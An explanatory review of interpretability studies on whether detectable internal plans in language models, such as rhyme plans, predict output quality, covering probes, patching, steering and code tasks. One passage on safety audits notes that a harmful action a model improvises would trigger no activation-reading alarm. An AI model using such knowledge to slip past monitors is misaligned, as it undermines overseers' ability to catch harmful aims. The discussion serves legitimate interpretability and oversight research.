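# When detectable internal plans fail to predict the quality of language model outputs

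## What an internal plan is and what it would have to predict

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which often carry information about text it has not yet written. An internal plan is a representation in these activations of something the model will output or aim at later, such as a rhyme word or the answer to a question. The term "plan" here does not imply intention or awareness. Many models also write out plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. Researchers can now detect both kinds of plan fairly often, but it is much less clear what a detected plan reveals about output quality. Quality here means whether the output meets the task's standard, such as whether a program passes its tests, a line rhymes, or an answer is correct.

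The best-known internal plan comes from a two-line poem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The sound of "it" activated representations of that rhyme, which then activated the candidate words.

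They then suppressed the candidate "rabbit" at the line break. The model tended to end on "habit" instead, and the rest of the line changed too. The altered line, which *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives in full, was "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the words "like a" that prepare for a comparison with an animal. When they suppressed both candidates and injected "green" in their place, it had an effect only at the line break. Across a random sample of 25 poems, a word injected in this way ended the line 70% of the time.

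This is strong evidence that the plan in this couplet has an effect, but weaker evidence about how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether their tools had missed plans in the rest or the model had not planned. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic have since found the same "rabbit" plan in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method that translates activations into English sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

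### How researchers read and change hidden states

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyming couplets in open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. The largest Gemma model among them, Google's Gemma-3-27B, has 62 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,376 numbers. The line break in a couplet therefore has 62 hidden states, any of which could contain a plan.

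Researchers usually look for an internal plan with a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from hidden states. Ma and Rui had each model complete 1,000 couplets, stored the hidden states at the line break, and labelled each with the rhyme word that the model went on to write. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is a hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights, and b contains a constant for each word in the vocabulary. The result is a probability for each word. They tested the probe on 200 unseen couplets. If a probe beats chance on such a test, the information is decodable. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation but leaves open whether the model uses it.

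A representation is causally used when changing it changes the output in the predicted way, so researchers have to intervene to test for use. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the matching hidden state from another. Ma and Rui, for instance, gave a model a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fright". At the position of "fright", they inserted the hidden state from a run whose line ended in "fear". The model continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", although that word was not in its prompt.

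Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state to push the output one way. To get the direction, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single position in a new poem. If the model finishes on an "-ain" word when it would otherwise have finished on an "-ick" word, the representation at that position influences the rhyme.

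The "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a sparse feature. Single numbers in a model's activations tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network that splits the activations into a very large number of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, and people label them by looking at the texts that activate them most. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million such features. Researchers suppress "rabbit" by turning its feature down, to zero or below, and letting the model continue. The auxiliary network reproduces the original activations only approximately, so an experimenter can miss a plan that no feature captures.

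### Forward and backward planning

A probe may be able to predict a model's later output even when the model has no plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes, and set two conditions.

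In forward planning, an early representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the target. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word has to be "a" or "an", and the choice depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. The model is planning backward if a representation of "accountant" is active at "is" and makes "an" more likely.

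Some cases meet the first condition but not the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" may already be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it has planned forward but not backward. The Haiku couplet meets both conditions because the "rabbit" feature influences both the final word and the "like a" that prepares for it.

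Both conditions concern a plan's effects, not whether those effects are good. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Maar and colleagues call planning "successful" when the representation causes the model to produce the target words, and the words leading up to the target make it more likely. In one of their examples, the first line is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", and the model, steered towards "-ight", continues with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering worked by their measure, but the line fails as the second half of a couplet because "light" does not rhyme with "wing".

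### Four questions about a detected plan

Four separate things can be true or false of any plan that a researcher detects:

- Is it decodable? A probe or similar tool can read it better than chance.
- Is it causally used? Changing it changes the output in the predicted way.
- Does it aim at the right target? The planned word, answer or action is one that would satisfy the task.
- Is it carried out well? The finished output meets the task's standard.

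A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. The best-documented gap is between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses. In the largest model of each of the three families that Ma and Rui tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break. Patching that position in Gemma-3-27B redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models kept using the rhyme word itself, one position earlier, instead of the information at the line break. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had already reported a similar result for grammar. It erased particular linguistic properties from a model's representations and found that the model did not use some properties that probes read easily.

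A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer positions changed the count, even though probes recovered little about it there. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a plan is absent.

A model can also use a plan that has the wrong target. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the Haiku work, reports that when researchers injected "green" into the carrot poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In another of their poems, which opens "There once was a bot named Claude", the same injection led the model to continue "who tried to be helpful and green". The mechanism that steers a line towards its ending works about as well for a bad ending as for a good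 one. Because the researchers planted these targets, the examples show that a model can use a plan with the wrong target but give little evidence of how often it does so without intervention.

A model can plan the right word and still write a bad sentence around it. Hanna and Ameisen report that, given a story in which all but one of the dogs leave, smaller models in the Qwen-3 family may write "there are 1 dog", which has the correct number but the wrong verb. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a related problem when they edited the plan in Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They suspect that the edit was applied at the wrong layer or captured only part of the plan, so these results may reflect a flawed edit more than a weakness in the model's planning.

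A good output also doesn't require a detectable plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a far smaller model. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", a good rhyme. They looked for features that represented a later word and that, when suppressed, would remove that word and change the words before it. They found none. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last position, as expected if the model was improvising. The strength of this negative result depends on the test. Maar and colleagues, who steer models with averaged hidden states instead of sparse features, report some planning in all 23 open models they tested, down to 1 billion parameters in size.

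### Naming plans and predicting success

A detector can do very well on the first question and provide no information about the last, as in this invented example. A researcher runs a model on 1,000 couplet prompts. In 950 runs, the detector finds a plan at the line break and correctly identifies the word that will end the second line. In the other 50, it finds no plan. Human readers then judge whether each couplet rhymes and makes sense, and 600 couplets pass.

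| | Good couplet | Failed couplet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan found | 570 | 380 | 950 |
| No plan found | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The detector identifies the planned word in 95% of runs, but 60% of couplets succeed whether or not it finds a plan. Across 1,000 couplets, predicting success when the detector finds a plan and failure otherwise would be correct 590 times, while always predicting success would be correct 600 times.

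The standard measure for this kind of prediction is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case, here a good couplet, above a random negative one, here a failed couplet, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector finds a plan in 570 of the 600 good couplets and 380 of the 400 failed ones, a rate of 0.95 for both. A good couplet scores higher than a failed one only when it has a detected plan and the failed one doesn't, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The two tie with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, half of which is 0.4525. The AUROC is therefore 0.0475 + 0.4525 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

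In this example, knowing that a plan is present does not help predict success. Knowing whether the plan is good might help a great deal, depending on why the 380 couplets failed. Suppose 350 of them failed because the planned word did not rhyme with the first line. The researcher can then check each planned word against a rhyming dictionary before the model writes the second line. A planned word that rhymes turns up in 570 of the 600 good runs and only 30 of the 400 failures, so the AUROC rises to about 0.94. The detector is the same, but the researcher now judges the plan by a standard from outside the model.

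Suppose instead that all 950 planned words rhymed, and that 380 lines failed because their middles made no sense. Neither the dictionary nor any other check on the target would help in that case; only a signal about execution would. The table is identical in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell from the 95% figure which one applies.

An AUROC well above 0.5 can also mislead. If prompts vary in difficulty, a detector can score well by separating easy prompts from hard ones, without detecting anything about the particular attempt. Within-task prediction rules this out because the detector has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

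These distinctions matter most to people who want to use plans as a warning sign. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes pre-release safety audits in which staff read models' activations for unstated suspicions and motives, and it warns that such readings can be wrong. Suppose an auditor finds a representation of deleting a user's files. The alarm is false if the model is not using that representation. If the model is using it but would carry out the deletion badly, the alarm is still useful, because a harmful aim is a reason to intervene however poor the execution. A harmful act that the model improvises, as Gemma-2-2B improvised its rhyme, would set off no alarm. An engineer who wants to know whether the model's code will work also needs warning when the model has the right plan but will carry it out badly, and a detector tested only on naming plans does not provide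 that.

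## Decoding studies and the interventions that test them

Much of the evidence that language models plan comes from decoding studies that don't test whether the model uses the information a probe can read. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a model's whole response from its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written any of the response. They studied eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them tuned to follow instructions.

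One probe had to predict the response's length in tokens. In a story task, the model received the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal, and the probe had to predict which of four animals would appear. In a multiple-choice task, the model had to explain itself before answering, so the probe had to predict the choice at least a sentence in advance. Other probes predicted the number of steps in a maths solution and whether an answer would be correct.

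All the probes did better than chance, and those trained on one collection of stories still beat chance on another. Accuracy stopped improving before the probes reached 128 hidden units, and such small probes are less likely to be computing the answer themselves. The models could not report the same information. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answers in advance, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length, and most tuned models did only slightly better.

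Dong and colleagues call this response planning, and they count it as established if a probe clearly beats chance. That definition is generous, because a probe that has only learned to detect questions that tend to get long answers will predict length well. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether the representations influence what the model writes.

### Re-testing the animal probe

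Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task and added an intervention. From 1,000 story openings, they kept the runs in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, usually 600 or more. They trained probes on the final token of the prompt and scored them by F1, which combines how many of an animal's cases a probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that animal. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing evenly among four animals would score about 0.25 at best. In Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

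Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the hidden states at the final token with those from the other prompt, at every layer at once. This is about as strong as an intervention on a single position can be. It forces the model to begin with the token it would have written after the other prompt, and whenever the model later attends to that position, only the other prompt's information is there. If the model were getting its animal from that position, it should write the other prompt's animal.

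It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched, and in more than 70% of cases the animal did not change. Llama-3-8B responded more than the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-32B had one of the better probe scores, but their software did not support patching it, so it is unknown whether the model uses the information.

They concede that several representations might jointly determine the animal, in which case an experimenter would have to change all of them. They still doubt that the models plan here, because so little in the sentences leads up to the animal. One continuation was "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and many other animals could be small and curious. But this argument only counts against backward planning. A model could choose a fox at the start and still write a sentence that would suit a cat.

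### Planning horizons and unused alternatives

A flexible probe may compute an answer that the hidden states do not contain in any usable form. To avoid this problem, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured mutual information instead. They trained small models on artificial tasks and used an auxiliary network to compress large blocks of hidden states into single codes from a fixed list. For two codes A and B, the mutual information is

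I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

summed over all pairs of values a and b. It is zero when knowing one code reveals nothing about the other, and it increases as each becomes more predictable from the other. One code summarised what the model had computed while reading the prompt. Others summarised the final-layer hidden state behind each token that it went on to write.

The prompt code was informative about tokens further ahead in some tasks than in others. In sentences from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine the next token, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. In a path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections of a small graph in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On routes with two intermediate stops, the prompt code contained more information about the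 second stop than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal.

Each graph had two correct routes and one incorrect decoy, with no overlap between them. This made it possible to ask whether the prompt code also contained information about the correct route that the model did not write. It did, and more than about the decoy:

| Route length | Training method | Information about the unused correct route, relative to the decoy | Routes solved |
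|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Predict the next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Predict several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

A detector that picked out the unused route would find a correct plan but wrongly predict the model's output.

At both route lengths, the more accurate model also had the higher ratio. This is only weak evidence of a link between internal alternatives and good performance, because it rests on two comparisons between models, and on the shorter routes the difference in accuracy is within the variation between training runs. The analysis also covers only graphs that the model solved, so it cannot show whether the ratio is lower when the model fails. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, and they use mutual information only for comparisons, not as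 a direct measure of planning.

### Predicting moves in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded sequences of actions. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model steered an agent through a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal. Each prompt showed the current grid and asked for one move: up, down, left or right.

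They stored hidden states at three token positions just before the model began its written reasoning, and again at three positions just after it. From these, a decoder trained on 3,000 runs had to predict the next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so that it could not simply extend its own earlier guesses. The scoring was strict. A prediction of N moves counted as correct only if every one of the first N matched what the model went on to do. The best decoder's published scores on 300 test runs were:

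| Consecutive moves predicted correctly | From states before reasoning | From states after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | below 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | below 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | below 3.8% | 0.006% |

Reasoning made the next move much easier to decode from the model's internal states. States taken after the reasoning predicted sequences of up to four moves better than states taken before it, but the earlier states were better for sequences of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the whole route and towards the next action.

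Random guessing is a weak baseline for this task. A decoder can learn regularities in the routes, such as straight stretches, without reading a plan, and these may explain some of its margin over guessing at five or more moves. A larger decoder did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze itself. It is also unclear what effect a plan for the fifth move could have, because the model chooses every move from a new prompt that shows only the current grid. Hidden states from the first prompt can therefore affect the fifth move only through the square where the first move leaves the agent.

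Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses these states to choose its next move. They built pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only the pairs where the model moved optimally in both grids, then patched hidden states from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, including those at the token positions that the decoder reads.

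Patching all layers at once did change the move, but only when applied at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the action. Those effects are close to guaranteed and don't isolate a plan, because replacing every layer at the grid's tokens amounts to giving the model the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the action forces it to output the other run's next token.

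### Rhymes at the line break

Rhyming couplets allow a cleaner test, because the first line determines the target sound and the model has to produce it only at the end of the second. Ma and Rui first tested how far ahead a probe can predict tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. In their couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probe predicted it far more accurately. The models evidently represent information about a distant word when the task depends on it.

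They then compared accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first word after it. A large advantage for the line break would suggest that the rhyme information is concentrated there and not just carried along. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

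The patching test used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "grief" and "pain". It patched one layer at a time and sampled 20 continuations for each pair. In Gemma-3-27B, the rate at the line break peaked at 63% at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), and ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Patching had little effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at any layer.

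The information might have been spread over several layers, so Ma and Rui also patched all layers of a position together. At the line break, this switched the rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, 1% in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B. At the last word of the first line, it switched the rhyme in 85%, 76% and 75%, respectively. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B rely on the last word, and the rhyme information at their line break is probably just a copy obtained by attending to that word.

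Because five pairs of lines are a small sample, Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering, using ten rhyme sounds and far more data. The same pattern appeared in all three models. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40.

### How the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B

Patching the last word in Gemma-3-27B works well in early layers but stops working around layer 30, when patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and they traced it to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one token position to another. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break back to the last word. The top three directed at least 95% of their attention to that word.

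Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top two or three together had almost none. Replacing the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui changed only the hidden states at the last word, recorded what the five heads then passed to the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

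This account of how a plan moves through one model is fairly complete. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break, and the second line then depends on it. It is unclear why no other tested model does the same. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models also had readable rhyme information at the line break, but patching there had no effect on either.

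### Why researchers disagree about rhyme planning

Maar and colleagues report measurements that largely agree with those of Ma and Rui, but they reach what looks like a very different conclusion, describing implicit planning as universal across their 23 open models. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

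Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a plan. Maar and colleagues count a steerable representation at the last word of the first line as forward planning. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as conditioning on the rhyme word. The last word is a poor place to look for a plan, because its hidden states have to represent that word anyway. Changing "fright" to "fear" there would change the rhyme even in a model that didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line and only then retrieved it from the first.

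The stronger evidence from Maar and colleagues concerns the words leading up to the rhyme. They gave a model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to supply the missing word. If the line had been leading up to a particular rhyme, the model should often produce that rhyme without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

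Hanna and Ameisen found no such preparation in Qwen3. They identified sparse features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, suppressed them, and strengthened the features for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a sizeable effect given that the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, they deleted the last word from both the original and the steered line and had the model complete each with steering still on. It produced the new rhyme equally often after either line.

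Hanna and Ameisen traced the features behind these rhymes and found a mechanism that needs little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active. They cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When they activated these features too soon, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens early.

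| Study | Where the researchers intervened | Test of the words in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break | None | The line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word and line break | Supply the last word with the first line removed | Some preparation in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Complete original and steered lines under steering | The rhyme moves, but the words do not prepare for it |

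The two tests of the words in between differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so their test can detect even a slight bias towards one rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering, and either may mask a weak influence from the words in between. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them, so the steering may have transferred only part of a plan.

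Preparing only a few words ahead would also fit both results. In one example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B continued a line about a brick house with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured the ending "sun and rain". The words "sun and" make "rain" likely, and everything before them could stay the same. Maar and colleagues traced this switch mainly to two attention heads, which usually affect the output only towards the end of a line. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen likewise found occasional features for a specific upcoming word that seemed to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

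The studies also differ in how specific a plan they look for. The plan found in Claude 3.5 Haiku was for a particular word, "rabbit", whereas these experiments mostly steer towards a sound that many words share. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. A model may represent the rhyme sound from the first line onwards and choose the word much later. This could also explain why Nainani and colleagues, who searched for features of specific words, found no plan behind Gemma-2-2B's rhyme.

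### When the model has more than one copy

An intervention on a decoded plan can fail even if the model uses that plan, because the model may hold the same information in several places. The probe may read a copy that the model doesn't use, and changing one copy will have no effect if the model can rely on another.

Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model rhymed poorly. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well, although its second lines led up to the rhyme slightly less reliably. Anyone who had blocked either one alone might have wrongly concluded that it played no part. Similarly, Ma and Rui saw no effect from replacing any one of the five attention heads.

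Whether this reply holds depends on what else the researchers tested. It is correct for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, and the matter is largely settled there, because Ma and Rui found the copy that these models use. For the animal stories, the question is still open. Hanna and Ameisen replaced every layer at the final token of the prompt, which rules out another copy at that position, but the choice could still depend on hidden states at earlier words in the prompt, or the model could make it later, while writing. In the grid world, Arghal and colleagues tested three layers one at a time, so their null result is compatible with a plan spread across many layers.

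Researchers cannot use the reply indefinitely to defend a claimed plan. Patching every layer at every position of a prompt replaces the prompt, which is bound to change the output. Someone who believes that Llama-3-8B chooses its animal in advance has to identify a smaller set of hidden states and show that changing them changes the animal.

Positive results can also mislead. Ma and Rui point out that the representation at the line break might affect the rhyme only when an experimenter inserts a conflicting one. The blocking experiment lends this concern some support, because Gemma-3-27B can still rhyme when later tokens cannot access the line break. Patching shows that the information there can control the rhyme, but not that the model needs it.

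### How these studies score success

These interventions can show that a model uses a plan, but their scores are weak evidence of whether the output is good. A successful patch, like successful steering, is meant to break the couplet's rhyme. The researchers also check rhymes by the last word alone. Given "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", Qwen3-32B wrote "Shadows conspire as the night takes its death", which passes as a rhyme but makes little sense.

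In one experiment, Hanna and Ameisen did check whether the output made sense. They steered models towards a particular word in the middle of a simple story, then checked whether the word appeared, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the preceding words had changed to fit it. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. This measures how well artificial steering works, so it may understate how well the model carries out its own plans.

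Maar and colleagues found the best evidence of a link with quality when they compared their measures of planning with how often each model rhymed correctly. All the measures rose with rhyming success across models and prompts. However, larger and instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on both, and some first lines are easier to rhyme, so the correlation does not show that a plan distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same couplet. The correlations weakened when Maar and colleagues kept only cases where the model rhymed reliably. A plan that took effect earlier in the line did not necessarily lead to a better rhyme, and some models produced a suitable rhyme word before the line had reached a natural end.

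The grid-world decoder has a similar limitation. Arghal and colleagues trained it on the moves that the model actually made, including the bad ones, so it may correctly predict a detour. To study the model's mistakes, they trained a separate probe to reconstruct its internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

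That figure probably overstates how well the reconstructed maps explain the model's wrong moves. In open areas, two of the four directions are often optimal, so a wrong move can easily fit an inaccurate map by chance. The maps were also a worse guide to the model's behaviour overall, since about 83% of its moves were optimal on them, compared with about 87% on the real grid.

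## Plans found in runs that fail

The most direct test of whether a plan predicts quality is to look for the same kind of plan in successful and failed runs. Few researchers have done this. Nainani and colleagues compared programs written by two versions of one small model, and Hanna and Ameisen compared right and wrong completions of short sentences. Both studies found plans in some of the failures.

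### Two tests for a plan

Nainani and colleagues look for sparse features that pass two tests, which they call future-token encoding and precursor influence.

Future-token encoding means that a feature promotes a token the model later writes. An active feature adds a direction d to the model's hidden state. The model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix U to score every token in the vocabulary, so the product Ud shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. A token counts as promoted if its score in Ud is among the K highest. In the worked examples, K is 10.

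To test for precursor influence, the researchers subtract αd from the hidden state at an early position, where α sets the strength, and have the model write the rest again. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the target changes, and the target disappears from the output. They count the model as planning if a feature passes both tests for a token that is not in the prompt. If a feature promotes a later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, they call it improvisation.

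This standard is stricter than one that requires only forward planning, because the words before the target must also change. Some cases classed as improvisation under this standard may therefore involve forward planning without backward planning.

Testing every feature at every position would take too long. They studied Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer, so a text of 100 tokens has more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position. The search narrows these down in stages:

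1. Find a small set of combinations that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction of the next token when everything else is switched off. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000.
2. Keep the features that encode some later token, and group those that share a layer, a position and a target. A group has about 50 members.
3. Suppress each group as a whole, at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
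4. For groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest position at which suppression still removes the target.
5. Test the remaining features for an effect just before the target, which would indicate improvisation.

Suppression sometimes makes the text incoherent. When the researchers suppressed an opening bracket in one program, the model wrote "the" over and over. This kind of failure removes the target whether or not the model had planned it, so the researchers leave such cases unclassified. They also leave cases unclassified when the target already appears in the prompt.

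The search can also produce false positives. Some features passed both tests even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted appeared later and the other nine were unrelated to the task. With tens of thousands of candidates, some of these matches could be coincidences.

### Programs that depend on a later token

The programming tasks came from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Gemma-2-2B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, solves 120 of them. Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60 of those and could classify 24, of which 13 involved planning and 11 improvisation.

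In one planning task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. Python counts from zero, so the correct code refers to position 1. A feature for "1" influenced the comma that introduces the sorting instruction, several tokens before the "1" itself. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

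Another task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in this formula influenced the opening bracket. Suppressing the feature made the model incorrectly add 1 to the previous tetrahedral number. This example is less certain than the sorting one, because an appendix gives the suppressed token as "1". A "1" already appears earlier in the program, so the researchers' rule would have excluded that token.

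In a third task, the model had to write a program that finds the largest number a list of digits can form, such as 9321 from 1, 2, 3 and 9. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first line of working code. With that feature suppressed, the model wrote a program that returned the largest single digit.

In all three cases, the program needed the plan in order to pass. The method makes this likely, though, because precursor influence requires the target token to disappear, and deleting a token from a working program usually breaks it.

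### Competing plans and wrong targets

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not had the extra training to follow instructions.

| Tasks, grouped by what the Instruct model did | Solved by Instruct | Solved by base |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Their search showed that the base model often planned on the 13 planning tasks too. They describe two of its failures in detail.

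On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which belongs to a different formula. It wrote 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 9 for n = 5 instead of 35. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. The failed run contained the right plan, but a competing plan outweighed it. A detector that searched only for the right plan would have found it and wrongly predicted success.

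Similar competition occurs in simpler tasks, such as closing brackets in code. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found that many components of a model promote tokens independently, some reliably and some not, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones dominate. Strengthening the reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%. These components promote the next token, so they are not plans, but here too the models failed even though a correct signal was present.

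The base model's failure on the largest-number task had a different cause. It planned towards "max", and the search found no alternative plan that would have led to the right program. The Instruct model gave the same wrong answer when the researchers suppressed its plan. A detector could have identified the base model's plan perfectly, but only someone who knew that the task required sorting could have seen that the plan was bad. Nainani and colleagues do not report the reverse experiment, adding a sorting plan to the base model, so it is unclear whether the wrong target was the base model's only problem.

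They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. Consistent with this, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found directions in base models that indicate or influence whether code is correct, and these still worked after instruction tuning. But tuning does not always help. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models did slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing between "a" and "an", though much worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

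### What the 24 tasks can show

The base model's six failures all fell among the 13 planning tasks. If they had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, the probability of this would be

C(13,6) / C(24,6) = 1,716 / 134,596 ≈ 0.013,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is a one-sided Fisher exact test, and the two-sided version gives 0.016. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although moving one or two tasks between groups would change the figure considerably.

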